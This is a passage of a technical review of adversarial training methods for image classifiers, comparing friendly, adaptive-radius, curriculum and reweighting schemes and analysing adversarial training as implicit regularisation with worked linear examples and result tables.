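MMA enlarges a margin by lowering the loss at the smallest change that makes the model misclassify the picture, where the correct label ties with the highest-scoring wrong label. Lowering the loss there puts the correct label ahead, so the nearest mistake moves further away. Ding's team prove that, for smooth models, this is also the direction in which the margin grows fastest, and they prove a weaker version for common non-smooth networks. Their result supports friendly examples in a way that FAT's Theorem 1 does not, because it shows that a small enough training step at the nearest mistake pushes the boundary away from the picture. It applies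 to FAT only approximately, since the first mistake that PGD finds need not be the nearest.

The same analysis explains how a fixed radius can fail. Lowering the worst loss in the ball raises a lower bound on the margin when the radius is smaller than the margin, but only an upper bound when the radius is larger. In the second case, the boundary may move closer to the picture even as the loss at the far edge falls. Ding and colleagues tracked the Euclidean margins of 500 CIFAR-10 training pictures. By the end of standard training, 37.8% of the margins were below 0.05, compared with 20.4% under MMA. Standard training had enlarged the margins of many pictures that were already safe and left other margins close to zero.

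MMA runs PGD at the picture's stored radius, then searches along the line between the original and the altered picture for the point where the label changes. It also needed an added loss on clean pictures, because without one the loss became so flat around each picture that PGD had trouble finding mistakes.

MMA is much less sensitive to its main setting than standard adversarial training. Raising $d_{\max}$ from 12/255 to 32/255 lowered clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 88.59% to 84.36%. Raising the radius of standard training from 8/255 to 16/255 lowered it from 85.14% to 68.86%, and at 24/255 the network did no better than chance. At a test radius of 8/255, however, the best MMA model was less than one point more robust than standard training under a large set of PGD attacks (47.18% accuracy against 46.47%), and TRADES reached 52.92%. MMA's training attacks are also not always mild, because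 they may change an image that the model resists by up to $d_{\max}$, which can be four times the usual radius.

Both methods pay for a search. Fakorede, Atsague and Tian (2024), in *Improving Adversarial Training using Vulnerability-Aware Perturbation Budget*, avoid it by computing the radius from the model's prediction on the clean picture:

$$\epsilon_i = \epsilon \cdot \exp\!\Big(\alpha\,\big[\,p_y(x_i) - \max_{k\ne y} p_k(x_i)\,\big]\Big)$$

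Here $\alpha$ sets the strength of the effect. The bracket is positive when the model is right, so those pictures get a radius above 8/255, and misclassified pictures get a smaller one. The reason given is that an attack of fixed size adds more loss to pictures whose loss is already high. This holds in the linear example, where ten steps add 0.70 to the loss of the misclassified input, 0.54 to that of the input near the boundary and 0.27 to that of the safe one. It may not hold in a deep network if a high-loss picture lies in a flat region. Like FAT, the rule protects vulnerable pictures, but it also strengthens the attack on every picture the model gets right.

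Adaptive radii are also useful outside image recognition. In *Adaptive Adversarial Training Does Not Increase Recourse Costs*, Hardy, Yetukuri and Liu (2023) studied models that make decisions about people, such as whether to grant a loan. Nobody knows the right radius for this kind of data. A rejected applicant needs to know what to change to be accepted, and adversarial training with a fixed radius makes that change larger. Hardy's team found that training with adaptive radii made the models more robust with little effect on the size of the change.

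### Limits on where the attack may go

A smaller ball weakens the attack in every direction. An alternative is to keep the ball the same size but exclude some of the points in it. In *Robust Sensible Adversarial Learning of Deep Neural Networks for Image Classification*, Kim and Wang (2022) forbid any change that crosses the boundary of the Bayes classifier, which gives each input its most probable label and so has the highest possible clean accuracy. Their "sensible" adversarial example is the point with the highest loss among those in the ball that the Bayes classifier still classifies correctly. If the Bayes classifier is wrong on the clean input, the attack leaves the input unchanged.

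A small example shows what the rule saves. Inputs are numbers between 0 and 1. Class 0 inputs are spread evenly over the lower half and class 1 inputs over the upper half, and a share $p > 0.5$ of all inputs belongs to class 1. The Bayes classifier puts its boundary at 0.5 and makes no errors on clean inputs.

Now suppose an attacker can move each input by $\epsilon$, with $\epsilon < 1/4$. If the boundary is at $t$, somewhere between $0.5-\epsilon$ and 0.5, the attacker succeeds on class 0 inputs above $t-\epsilon$ and class 1 inputs below $t+\epsilon$. The robust error is

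$$\mathcal{R}_{\text{rob}}(t) = 2(1-p)\big(\tfrac12 - t + \epsilon\big) + 2p\big(t+\epsilon-\tfrac12\big)$$

The factors of 2 appear because each class occupies an interval of length one half. The expression rises with $t$ at a rate of $2(2p-1)$, which is positive, so moving the boundary left reduces the robust error. This stops at $t = 0.5-\epsilon$, where the second term reaches zero and moving further left would only increase the robust error on class 0. The most robust boundary therefore misclassifies the clean class 0 inputs between $0.5-\epsilon$ and 0.5, giving a clean error of $2(1-p)\epsilon$.

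With $p=0.6$ and $\epsilon=0.1$, the boundary moves to 0.4. Clean error rises from zero to 8%, while robust error falls from 20% to 16%. The trade-off gets worse as the classes become more equal. With $p=0.51$, clean error rises to 9.8% and robust error falls by only 0.4 points.

Under the sensible rule, a class 0 input at 0.45 may move up to 0.5 but not past it. The Bayes classifier then makes no errors under attack, and Kim and Wang prove in general that it minimises the sensible robust error. A real attacker does not obey the rule and still succeeds on 20% of inputs in the first case. Whether these are failures depends on the correct label after the change, and in this example every input above 0.5 belongs to class 1.

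This reason is weaker for photographs. Kim and Wang acknowledge that a change of 8/255 does not noticeably alter the class of a CIFAR-10 picture, and attribute the remaining loss of accuracy to networks that are too small to be both accurate and robust. The Bayes classifier is unknown for photographs, so their training algorithm uses the network itself instead and limits the loss from altered pictures. They report clean accuracy above 90% on CIFAR-10.

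Salient-information-preserving adversarial training (SIP-AT) restricts the attack to certain pixels. Redgrave and Czajka (2025), in *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy*, start from the idea that adversarial training destroys features that are useful but fragile. They mark the important parts of each picture in a map $\mathcal{M}(x)$, with 1 for important and 0 for the rest, and erase the attack there:

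$$\delta' = \delta \cdot \big(1-\mathcal{M}(x)\big)$$

A person can draw the map, or a trained network can supply it. For CIFAR-10, the team used a wide network already trained with standard adversarial training. They computed how strongly its output depended on each colour value and marked the smallest set of values that accounted for half of the total dependence. At test time, the attacker may change every pixel.

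On CIFAR-10, SIP-AT raised a ResNet-18's clean accuracy from 74.39% to 82.34% and a wide network's from 83.85% to 86.07%, but it lowered the wide network's accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255 by nine points. The ResNet-18 also benefited indirectly from a larger robust network, which supplied its maps.

A 2024 method called pixel-reweighted adversarial training (PART) does the reverse, limiting changes outside the important regions. In Redgrave and Czajka's tests, PART also raised the ResNet-18's clean accuracy, to 79.99%, but lowered the wide network's. Since opposite choices of pixels both helped the ResNet-18, part of the gain may come from a weaker attack. A random map of the same size would be a good control.

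Redgrave and Czajka defend their emphasis on small changes with a survey of 330 people, who judged whether pictures of birds had been altered. They nearly always missed changes of 1/255 but recognised more than 80% of the pictures altered by 8/255. Changes at the usual radius of 8/255 can therefore be visible, at least in pictures of 224 × 224 pixels and to people who have just seen an example.

### Easy examples first

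Curriculum methods start with weak attacks and build up to the full one. The closest to FAT is adversarial training with early stopping (ATES), by Sitawarin, Chakraborty and Wagner (2020), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness Through Progressive Hardening*. It appeared a month after FAT, and Zhang and colleagues describe it as an independent proposal that supports their own formulation. ATES looks for the highest loss in the ball subject to an upper limit $\lambda$ on the lead of the wrong label:

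$$\max_{\delta\in\mathcal{S}} L(\theta, x+\delta, y) \quad\text{subject to}\quad \max_{k\neq y} p_k(x+\delta) - p_y(x+\delta) \le \lambda$$

PGD stops once a wrong class's probability exceeds the true class's by more than $\lambda$, which rises from 0 to 1 during training. When $\lambda$ is 0, the attack stops as soon as it crosses the decision boundary, like PGD-K-0. When $\lambda$ is 1, it never stops early, because one probability can't exceed another by more than 1.

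FAT's objective minimises the loss above a threshold, and ATES maximises it below one. With two classes they meet at the same place. A lead of $\lambda$ means probabilities of $(1+\lambda)/2$ and $(1-\lambda)/2$, which corresponds to FAT's margin

$$\rho = \ln\frac{1+\lambda}{1-\lambda}$$

A margin of $\rho=0.1$ is thus the same as a lead of about 0.05. For two classes, Sitawarin and colleagues also prove that stopping early can solve their problem exactly. Limiting the lead is then the same as capping the loss at $-\ln((1-\lambda)/2)$, and all points in the ball that reach the cap are equally good. With more classes, the cap differs from point to point, and the stopping rule is a heuristic.

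Because $\lambda$ is a difference in probability, it means the same for every picture, whereas $\tau$ extra steps may move one picture much further than another. But raising $\lambda$ can quickly restore the full attack. In the linear example, PGD-10 moves the input near the boundary to a score margin of −0.65. The wrong label then leads by only 0.31 in probability, so ATES no longer shortens that attack once $\lambda$ reaches one third.

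Sitawarin's team saw something similar in deep networks. At 8/255 their runs were much like standard adversarial training, and the benefits grew with the radius. On CIFAR-10 with a small ResNet, the final version of the method raised clean accuracy from 80.67% to 83.99% at 8/255 and from 41.68% to 52.58% at 24/255. Accuracy under AutoAttack fell somewhat in both cases. On MNIST's handwritten digits, standard adversarial training at a radius of 0.45 produced a network that gave the same output for every picture. Changing the optimiser, learning rate or random seed did not help, but the curriculum raised clean accuracy to 97.87%.

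A simpler curriculum can also make training work at a large radius. Ding's team increased the radius of standard training from zero to its full value over 50 epochs, regardless of the model's predictions. At 24/255, this raised clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 10.90% to 58.36%. At 8/255, it changed clean accuracy and robustness by at most half a point each. Starting with weaker attacks therefore helps a great deal when the full radius is large, and this doesn't require checking for the model's first mistake.

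Dynamic adversarial training (DAT), which Wang, Ma and colleagues introduced in 2019, measures instead how much the attack still has to gain. Its first-order stationarity score is

$$c(x+\delta) = \epsilon\,\lVert\nabla_x L\rVert_1 - \langle \delta, \nabla_x L\rangle$$

where the gradient is taken at the altered picture. The first term estimates how much the loss could rise if every colour value sat at the most harmful edge of the ball, and the second how much of that the current change already achieves. The score is zero when no small move within the ball would raise the loss. DAT stops PGD once the score falls below a threshold, which Sitawarin and colleagues, following the original schedule, lowered from 0.5 to zero over 80 epochs.

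This rule can treat inputs in the opposite way from FAT. Before any attack, the three inputs of the linear example have scores of 0.18 (safe), 0.41 (near the boundary) and 0.59 (misclassified). With a threshold of 0.5 checked before each step, the rule leaves the first two unaltered and moves the misclassified one three steps further into the wrong region. PGD-10-0 leaves the misclassified input alone and attacks the other two. An attack that is "weak" because it converged poorly and one that is "weak" because it barely succeeds may therefore be weak on different inputs.

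*Curriculum Adversarial Training* (Cai, Du and colleagues, 2018) introduced the oldest of these curricula, known as CAT. CAT strengthens the attacks during training by increasing the number of PGD steps. It also uses one technique to stop the model from forgetting earlier attacks and another to help it generalise. Cai and colleagues reported that CAT improved worst-case accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 25%. Sitawarin's team later found that it obscures the gradients that attacks rely on, which makes a model look more robust than it is.

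*Ignition Phase* (2025) notes that researchers often present CAT as better than standard training in general, but reports more mixed results under standardised evaluation.

### Extra examples and unequal weights

Helper-based adversarial training (HAT), which Rade and Moosavi-Dezfooli published in 2022, leaves the attack at full strength and adds a counterweight. Strong training examples can push the decision boundary further from a picture than robustness requires, at the expense of neighbouring classes. HAT continues the attack's change to twice its length and trains on the resulting "helper" picture as well. As *Improving Adversarial Robustness by Putting More Regularizations on Less Robust Samples* writes it, the loss for one picture, with $x'$ as the PGD example, is

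$$L(\theta,x,y) + \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(f_\theta(x)\,\|\,f_\theta(x')\big) + \gamma\, L\big(\theta,\; x + 2(x'-x),\; \hat{y}\big)$$

The first two terms are the TRADES loss. In the third, $\hat y$ is the label that an ordinarily trained network gives to $x'$. That network is easy to fool, so the label is often wrong, and *Conserve-Update-Revise to Cure Generalization and Robustness Trade-off in Adversarial Training* (2024) describes the helpers as wrongly labelled examples. If the attack moves a colour value by 8/255, the helper moves it by 16/255. The TRADES terms train the model to keep its prediction the same at the attacked point, and the helper term trains it to predict the other class at the helper point, so the decision boundary should end up between the two.

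HAT's clean accuracy was 1.1 points higher than TRADES's on CIFAR-10 in one comparison using a wide network, but 1.8 points lower on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes. ST-AT, a 2023 method, also trains on extra examples alongside full-strength adversarial ones, but it chooses "collaborative" examples, whose loss is much lower than their neighbours'.

*Geometry-Aware Instance-Reweighted Adversarial Training* (2020), or GAIRAT, changes the weight of each picture. It comes from a team that includes several of FAT's authors, and it counts PGD steps much as FAT does. The count $\kappa$ is the number of steps at which the model is still right. Unlike FAT, the attack then continues to its full length, and $\kappa$ only determines the weight of the resulting example:

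$$w = \tfrac12\Big(1+\tanh\big(\lambda + 5\,(1-2\kappa/K)\big)\Big)$$

With $\lambda=0$ and $K=10$, GAIRAT gives a weight of almost 1 to a picture that the model already gets wrong. The weight is 0.88 if the fourth step fools the model, 0.5 if the fifth does, and 0.12 if the sixth does. A picture that survives all ten steps has a weight of about 0.00005. GAIRAT then divides the weights by their sum within each batch. Training begins with equal weights, because the number of steps needed to fool the model means little until the model has learned something.

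### More weight on boundary pictures, or less?

FAT and GAIRAT recommend different treatment for pictures near the boundary. The linear example makes the difference concrete. The update multiplies each altered input by a factor that depends on its loss and, in GAIRAT, its weight. If the three inputs form one batch, their shares of the total are:

| Input | PGD-10 | FAT (PGD-10-0) | GAIRAT |
|---|---|---|---|
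| Misclassified | 43% | 40% | 58% |
| Near the boundary | 36% | 35% | 42% |
| Safe | 21% | 26% | under 0.01% |

FAT shifts influence slightly toward the safe input, while GAIRAT removes that input almost entirely.

Both start from the observation that networks cannot fit all the examples a full-length attack produces. *Geometry-Aware Instance-Reweighted Adversarial Training* reports that even large networks hardly reached zero error on adversarial training pictures within 100 epochs. It argues that the model should therefore use its limited capacity where the boundary still needs adjusting. Safe pictures become more numerous as training proceeds, and with equal weights they may outweigh the vulnerable ones. The paper also argues that the loss alone no longer corrects this imbalance, because adversarial training teaches the model to avoid large losses. FAT deals with limited capacity by making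 the hard examples easier.

The two remedies can be combined, since one controls how far a picture moves and the other controls how much weight it gets in the loss. The GAIRAT paper combines them in a version called GAIR-FAT. MMA also does both. It attacks pictures near the boundary only as far as the boundary, and it drops the adversarial loss on pictures whose margin exceeds $d_{\max}$.

The disagreement is over why a picture lies near the boundary. Balaji's team think that such pictures are often ambiguous, in which case extra weight forces the model to draw a boundary around a doubtful label. But a picture may also lie there because the model has not yet learned it, in which case it deserves more attention. Ding's team suspect this explains the many margins that standard training leaves near zero. Neither $\kappa$ nor IAAT's radius distinguishes ambiguous pictures from unlearned ones.

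Experiments partly support each side. In the comparison that included HAT, GAIRAT led standard training by almost ten points under PGD-20 on CIFAR-10 but fell behind it under AutoAttack, so its apparent gain is poor evidence that its weighting of pictures helps. *Improving Adversarial Robustness by Putting More Regularizations on Less Robust Samples* proposes a method that also favours vulnerable pictures, but more gently. It multiplies the TRADES penalty by $1-p_y(x')$, so the penalty grows as the probability of the correct label under attack falls. This method reached 87.65% clean accuracy, against 85.86% for TRADES, and slightly higher accuracy under AutoAttack. It also softens the training labels, which may account for some of the improvement. In support of the other side, Wang, Ye and colleagues found in their 2026 experiment on boundary pictures that weakening the attack on those pictures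 reduced robustness very little.

### The methods side by side

The table compares each method's extra compute with that of standard adversarial training using the same maximum number of steps. Every method except MMA also needs a training radius $\epsilon$, though IAAT uses it only to get started.

| Method | What it changes | Signal | Extra cost | Further settings to tune |
|---|---|---|---|---|
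| FAT | Length of the attack | First mistake | None; fewer steps | $\tau$ and its schedule |
| IAAT | Radius per picture | Whether PGD succeeds | One or two more attacks per picture | $\gamma$, smoothing, warm-up |
| MMA | Radius per picture | Distance to the boundary | Search along a line | $d_{\max}$ |
| Sensible learning | Allowed region | Bayes boundary, replaced in practice by the model | No extra network | Limit on the loss |
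| SIP-AT | Allowed pixels | Map of important regions | A trained robust network, or human drawings | Share of pixels to protect |
| CAT | Number of steps | Progress of training | None from the shorter attacks | Schedule of steps |
| DAT | Length of the attack | Stationarity score | None; fewer steps | Schedule of the threshold |
| ATES | Length of the attack | Lead of the wrong label | None; slightly faster | Schedule of $\lambda$ |
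| HAT | Adds helper pictures | Label from an ordinary network | That network, and a further loss term | $\beta$, $\gamma$ |
| GAIRAT | Weight per picture | Steps until the first mistake | Very little | $\lambda$, length of the equal-weight phase |

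## In what sense does a mild attack regularise a model?

Regularisation is any change to training that favours some models over others that fit the training data about equally well. The aim is usually a simpler or smoother model that does better on new data. Many regularisers penalise large weights. Ridge regression penalises the sum of the squared weights, and Lasso penalises the sum of their absolute values, which tends to make many weights exactly zero.

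Adversarial training has no explicit penalty, but when the changes to the input are small, it acts as if it had one. Stopping the attack early reduces this implicit penalty for images near the decision boundary and leaves it unchanged for images far away.

### The penalty inside the worst-case loss

Suppose an attack changes a picture $x$ by a small amount $\delta$. A first-order approximation treats the loss near $x$ as a plane with a constant slope:

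$$L(\theta, x+\delta, y) \approx L(\theta,x,y) + \sum_j g_j\,\delta_j, \qquad g_j = \frac{\partial L}{\partial x_j}$$

The $g_j$ are the entries of the gradient that PGD follows. The sum is largest when every $\delta_j$ has size $\epsilon$ and the same sign as $g_j$. Each colour value then contributes $\epsilon|g_j|$, which gives

$$\max_{\delta\in\mathcal{S}} L(\theta,x+\delta,y) \approx L(\theta,x,y) + \epsilon\,\lVert\nabla_x L\rVert_1$$

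The worst-case loss is therefore approximately the clean loss plus $\epsilon$ times the $\ell_1$ norm of the input gradient, which is the sum of the absolute values of its entries. Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues derive this result, and its equivalents for other kinds of attack, in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* (2018). If the attack limits the Euclidean length of the change, the penalty is on the Euclidean length of the gradient. Drucker and LeCun proposed essentially that penalty in 1991 to improve accuracy on new data, and called it "double backpropagation".

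Random noise of the same size changes the loss much less, because the effects of its individual entries mostly cancel. If all 3,072 entries of a CIFAR-10 picture's gradient were equally large, noise with random signs would typically change the loss by about 1/55 as much as the attack does.

Measured gradients fit this account. In *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients*, Rodríguez-Muñoz, Wang and Torralba (2024) compared two ImageNet classifiers with the same transformer architecture. The average $\ell_1$ norm of the input gradient was 3,892 after ordinary training and 37 after adversarial training. For the adversarially trained model, the norm averaged 76 on images where the PGD-10 attack succeeded and 11 on images where it failed.

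### Where the approximation fails

For the linear model in the earlier worked example, the worst-case loss has an exact formula. The full attack lowers every margin $m$ by $\epsilon\lVert w\rVert_1$, which was 1.0 in that example, so the loss becomes

$$\ln\big(1+e^{-(m-\epsilon\lVert w\rVert_1)}\big)$$

The logistic loss curves upwards, so the first-order formula underestimates how much the attack raises it. For the input with a margin of 0.35, the formula predicts a rise of 0.41, but the loss rises by 0.54. For the safe input, with a margin of 1.50, it predicts a rise of 0.18, but the loss rises by 0.27.

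In a deep network, the gradient also changes from point to point. Many networks use ReLU units, which output their input when it is positive and zero otherwise. A ReLU network divides the space of pictures into cells and is linear within each cell, but its slope can change abruptly at the edges, so the gradient at the clean picture contains no information about the slope in the next cell.

Adversarial training makes the first-order approximation more accurate. In *Adversarial Training is a Form of Data-dependent Operator Norm Regularization*, Roth, Kilcher and Hofmann (2019) measured how far CIFAR-10 networks departed from linearity as inputs moved away from test images. The adversarially trained network stayed close to linear out to its training radius, unlike the ordinarily trained one. The first-order penalty therefore describes a network better late in adversarial training than at the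 start.

The size of the perturbation also matters. Johnson and Rim (2026), in *Adversarial Training Without Input Gradients via Low-Rank Householder Expansions*, trained networks on handwritten digits with a penalty derived from a linearised network. Their models were as robust as ones trained with 40-step PGD when the perturbation was at most 1.2% of the image's Euclidean norm, but less robust when it was larger.

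### What early stopping does to the penalty

An attack that stops early does not use the whole ball. If it starts at the clean picture, its effective radius is roughly

$$r = \min\{\epsilon,\; d + \tau\alpha\}$$

where $d$ is the distance the attack travels to its first mistake, including any overshoot, and $\tau\alpha$ is the length of the extra steps. For a picture that the model already misclassifies, $d$ is zero. The first-order penalty becomes $r\lVert\nabla_x L\rVert_1$, so it is smaller for pictures near the boundary and the same as before for pictures that the attack cannot flip.

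The logistic loss shows the effect exactly. With $\tau=0$ and very small steps, the friendly loss of a linear model is

$$\ell(m) = \begin{cases} \ln(1+e^{-m}) & \text{if } m<0\\ \ln 2 & \text{if } 0\le m\le \epsilon\lVert w\rVert_1\\ \ln\big(1+e^{-(m-\epsilon\lVert w\rVert_1)}\big) & \text{if } m>\epsilon\lVert w\rVert_1 \end{cases}$$

Misclassified inputs keep their clean loss. Correctly classified inputs that the attack can move to the boundary all have a loss of about 0.69, and those it can't move that far have the full worst-case loss. Kim and Wang's training loss also has clean, constant and adversarial parts. Their attack stops before the probability of the correct label falls below a threshold $c$, and with $c=0.5$ their loss is identical to the friendly one in this example.

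The constant middle part caps the penalty. For the input with a margin of 0.35, the friendly attack moves it to the boundary and raises the loss by 0.16, while the full attack raises it by 0.54. Doubling $\epsilon$ increases the full attack's rise to 1.29 but leaves the friendly one unchanged, because the boundary is no further away. For any input that the attack can flip, friendly training raises the loss by at most $\ln 2$, however large $\epsilon$ becomes, whereas the rise under standard adversarial training has no upper limit. The cap affects fewer inputs as training succeeds, because more of them move out of the attack's reach.

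### Why FAT does not descend its own objective

FAT's updates are not gradient descent on the bound in Theorem 1, and a linear model with two classes shows how far the two differ. The derivation below is original to this report. The closest published observation is from Kim and Wang, who point out that a loss has no gradient where it is constant, while training on the altered picture as a fixed input still provides one.

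For every example that the attack can push to a margin of $-\rho$, the loss under FAT's objective is

$$\ln(1+e^{\rho})$$

This is 0.744 for $\rho=0.1$. It depends on neither the weights nor the example, so its gradient with respect to the parameters is zero.

FAT learns because its update ignores part of the gradient. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting and Advancing Fast Adversarial Training Through the Lens of Bi-Level Optimization*, write the full gradient of a training loss at an attacked picture $\tilde x(\theta)$ as

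$$\frac{dL}{d\theta} = \nabla_\theta L(\theta,\tilde x) + \Big(\frac{d\tilde x}{d\theta}\Big)^{\!\top}\nabla_{\tilde x}L$$

The term $\nabla_\theta L$ is the gradient with the picture held fixed. The other term, the implicit gradient, accounts for the attack producing a different picture when the parameters change.

For the friendly example these terms cancel. If a picture has label $y=+1$ and stays fixed, increasing the model's constant $b$ by a small amount $h$ raises its margin by $h$ and lowers its loss by $sh$, where $s=1/(1+e^{-\rho})$ is the slope of the loss. But rerunning the attack would move the picture further, until its margin was $-\rho$ again, and this would raise the loss by $sh$. The loss would not change overall, but FAT's update includes only the fall.

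The worst-case attack, by contrast, always moves the input by $-y\epsilon\,\mathrm{sgn}(w)$, which does not depend on $b$ and stays the same under small changes to nonzero weights. The implicit gradient is therefore zero, and holding the picture fixed gives the true gradient, as in Danskin's theorem.

FAT's update still has a clear meaning. If the friendly example lies at a distance $r$ from the clean input, the gradient with the picture held fixed is

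$$\nabla_w L = -s\,\big(y\,x - r\,\mathrm{sgn}(w)\big)$$

where $s$ is now the slope at that example. A descent step adds a multiple of $yx$ to the weights, which raises the clean margin. It also moves every weight towards zero by an amount proportional to $sr$, as a Lasso penalty would. Standard adversarial training does the same with $\epsilon$ in place of $r$ and its own slope.

Each FAT update is therefore a correct gradient step on the worst-case loss in a smaller ball, as long as we treat the ball's radius as constant during the step. Mądry and colleagues use a similar argument to defend attacks that miss the true maximum. They apply Danskin's theorem to a smaller set of changes, in which the example PGD found is the maximum. In effect, FAT is adversarial training with a separate radius for each image, recalculated at every update.

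Because the radii keep changing, no single loss has to fall during training, and FAT's training loss is a poor measure of its progress.

An implicit gradient can appear whenever the attack and the training use different objectives, including in Robey and colleagues' scheme. The bi-level paper includes this term in a fast training method and reports 45.19% accuracy under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10, compared with 41.87% for a single-step baseline. The method also changes the attack, so the term may not account for the whole gain. Adding the term to FAT would stop the model from learning from the pictures that the attack can flip.

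A gradient step in standard adversarial training can also raise the loss it is meant to reduce. Sabelli (2026), in *Homogenization of ℓ2-Adversarial Training in High-Dimensions*, states that Danskin's theorem requires the worst attack to be unique, or all the worst attacks to give the same gradient. Suppose instead that two worst attacks tie at parameters $a=b=0$, with losses that change as $2a+b$ and $-2a+b$. A gradient step against the first attack, with step size $h$, changes $a$ by $-2h$ and $b$ by $-h$. The first loss falls by $5h$, but the second rises by $3h$, so the worst-case loss rises. Lowering only $b$ would reduce both losses.

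Latorre, Krawczuk and colleagues (*Finding Actual Descent Directions for Adversarial Training*, 2023) used a counterexample to refute the claim by Mądry's team that any worst-case attack gives a descent direction. On CIFAR-10, their corrected method gained robustness faster early in training. But ordinary PGD training did better on networks that combine ReLU with batch normalisation, which the researchers say current theory cannot explain. Training on the exact worst-case attack therefore has a smaller theoretical advantage than the usual appeals to Danskin's theorem suggest.

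### When the penalty helps

Linear regression is the case that theory describes most completely. Ribeiro, Bach and colleagues (2023), in *Regularization properties of adversarially-trained linear regression*, show that $\ell_\infty$ adversarial training with a squared loss minimises

$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\big(|e_i|+\epsilon\lVert w\rVert_1\big)^2 = \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\big(e_i^2 + 2\epsilon|e_i|\,\lVert w\rVert_1 + \epsilon^2\lVert w\rVert_1^2\big)$$

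where $e_i$ is the model's error on clean example $i$. The formula resembles Lasso, and on a small medical dataset the two methods gave almost the same coefficients at every strength. But the middle term on the right depends on the errors, so the penalty weakens as the fit improves.

A model with more weights than training examples can usually fit the data exactly in many ways. Adversarial training at any radius below a certain threshold gives the same solution, the exact fit with the smallest $\lVert w\rVert_1$. At a very large radius, all the weights become zero.

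With a single example, the best model changes abruptly as the attack gets stronger. If the input has Euclidean length 1, the target is 1 and the attack is limited to Euclidean length $\epsilon$, the best model fits the example perfectly when $\epsilon$ is below 1 and always outputs zero when $\epsilon$ is above 1. Something similar may happen when networks give every picture the same label under a strong attack.

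For a linear model, weakening the attack can therefore repair a failed fit, gradually improve the fit or have no effect, depending on the starting radius. Ribeiro and colleagues also found that the best training radius did not always match the test radius. When they predicted a trait of wheat plants from 1,000 genetic features, tuned adversarial training clearly beat the smallest exact fit. With many more features, the two did about equally well.

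A practical advantage over Lasso is that a good radius does not depend on how noisy the data are. For normally distributed noise, the radius scales with $\sqrt{(\log p)/n}$ for $p$ features and $n$ examples, while the standard Lasso penalty also depends on the noise level.

Sabelli studied how the penalty changes during training, for Euclidean attacks on linear regression with normally distributed inputs. Up to constant factors, the adversarial loss evolves as it would in ridge regression with a penalty and learning rate that both adapt over time. If training converges, it ends at a ridge solution. *Kernel Learning with Adversarial Features* (2025) extends results for linear models to kernel methods, which can fit curved functions. These results cover the choice of radius but not FAT's stopping rule, because regression has no first misclassification to trigger it.

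For deep networks, Roth and colleagues prove that adversarial training is equivalent to penalising the operator norm, the largest factor by which the network can amplify a small change. Their proof requires the whole perturbation ball to lie inside one ReLU cell and the attack to use very large steps. The attack must also maximise the change in the network's outputs, as in TRADES, rather than the cross-entropy. In their CIFAR-10 experiments, networks trained with the penalty were as robust as adversarially trained networks with the same clean accuracy.

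The proof treats each attack step as one round of the power method, a standard procedure that finds the most amplified direction by repetition. If an attack stops after one step because the picture's predicted label has flipped, it has had only one round, so its direction may be far from the most amplified one. Early stopping may therefore weaken a friendly attack's direction as well as reduce its length, and the effective radius does not capture the effect of direction.

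Another line of theory treats the penalty as a measure of the decision boundary's length, as *Duality for the Adversarial Total Variation* (2026) explains for two classes. *Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks* (Lunk, Garreau and colleagues, 2026) studies such an objective for networks with one hidden layer. As the data and the network grow and $\epsilon$ shrinks at a suitable rate, the best networks approach a classifier that has the lowest possible clean loss and, among all such classifiers, the smallest combination of average input gradient and complexity.

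As the attack radius approaches zero, the penalty does not reduce clean accuracy and only decides between equally good classifiers. This is regularisation in the most favourable sense, but the theorem does not show that a radius of 8/255 is small enough to achieve it on photographs.

### A smaller radius, a gradient penalty or softer labels

Since a friendly attack reduces the penalty, a simpler method might have the same effect. The table compares the methods on the linear example. It gives the rate at which each method's loss rises with $\lVert w\rVert_1$ when the clean margin is fixed, divided by $\epsilon$. A higher number means a stronger push towards smaller weights. For FAT, the effective radius is also held fixed, as it is in FAT's update.

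| Method | Safe input (margin 1.50) | Near the boundary (0.35) | Misclassified (−0.35) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training, PGD-10 | 0.38 | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| FAT, $\tau=0$ | 0.38 | 0.20 | 0 |
| FAT, $\tau=4$ | 0.38 | 0.49 | 0.27 |
| Standard training at $\epsilon/2$ | 0.13 | 0.27 | 0.35 |
| Gradient penalty with weight $\epsilon$ | 0.18 | 0.41 | 0.59 |
| Label smoothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Label smoothing trains the model towards less extreme probabilities, such as 0.95 for the correct label instead of 1. If the wrong label's target is $q$, the logistic loss becomes

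$$\ln(1+e^{-m}) + q\,m$$

The added term discourages confidence by penalising large margins. With $q=0.05$, the loss is lowest at a margin of 2.94. But the loss does not contain $\lVert w\rVert_1$, so two models with the same margins on clean inputs have the same loss, even if an attack can change one model's margins much more than the other's. Label smoothing may still limit the weights indirectly, because ever larger margins no longer reduce the loss. If this account is right, models should become less confident but not dependably more robust.

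The input gradient can be a misleading measure of an attack's effect. At a margin of 2.94 the smoothed loss is flat, so its input gradient is zero, but an attack of radius $\epsilon$ still lowers the margin by $\epsilon\lVert w\rVert_1$.

A gradient penalty adds $\epsilon\lVert\nabla_x L\rVert_1$ directly to the loss and needs no attack. First-order theory predicts that it will match adversarial training at small radii and do worse at larger ones. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues found this pattern on ImageNet when they compared the penalty with PGD-3 adversarial training at a radius of 4/255, using the same transformer for both.

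| | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack, 1/255 | AutoAttack, 2/255 | AutoAttack, 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient penalty | 77.78% | 72.04% | 66.20% | 51.58% |
| Adversarial training | 77.20% | 72.46% | 67.38% | 56.12% |

The penalty took 63% of the time per batch. The team acknowledge that the adversarially trained model might have done better at the two smaller radii if it had been trained with a smaller radius.

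Earlier work had found gradient penalties much less effective. Roth and colleagues say this is because a single gradient is a poor guide to the most amplified direction. The ImageNet study instead attributes it to the network's ReLU units. In a ResNet-50 with ReLU, the penalty sharply reduced clean accuracy and hardly improved robustness. When the team replaced ReLU with GELU, a smooth alternative, the penalty did almost as well as adversarial training. Both explanations may be right, since a single gradient is accurate over a wider neighbourhood when the slope changes smoothly.

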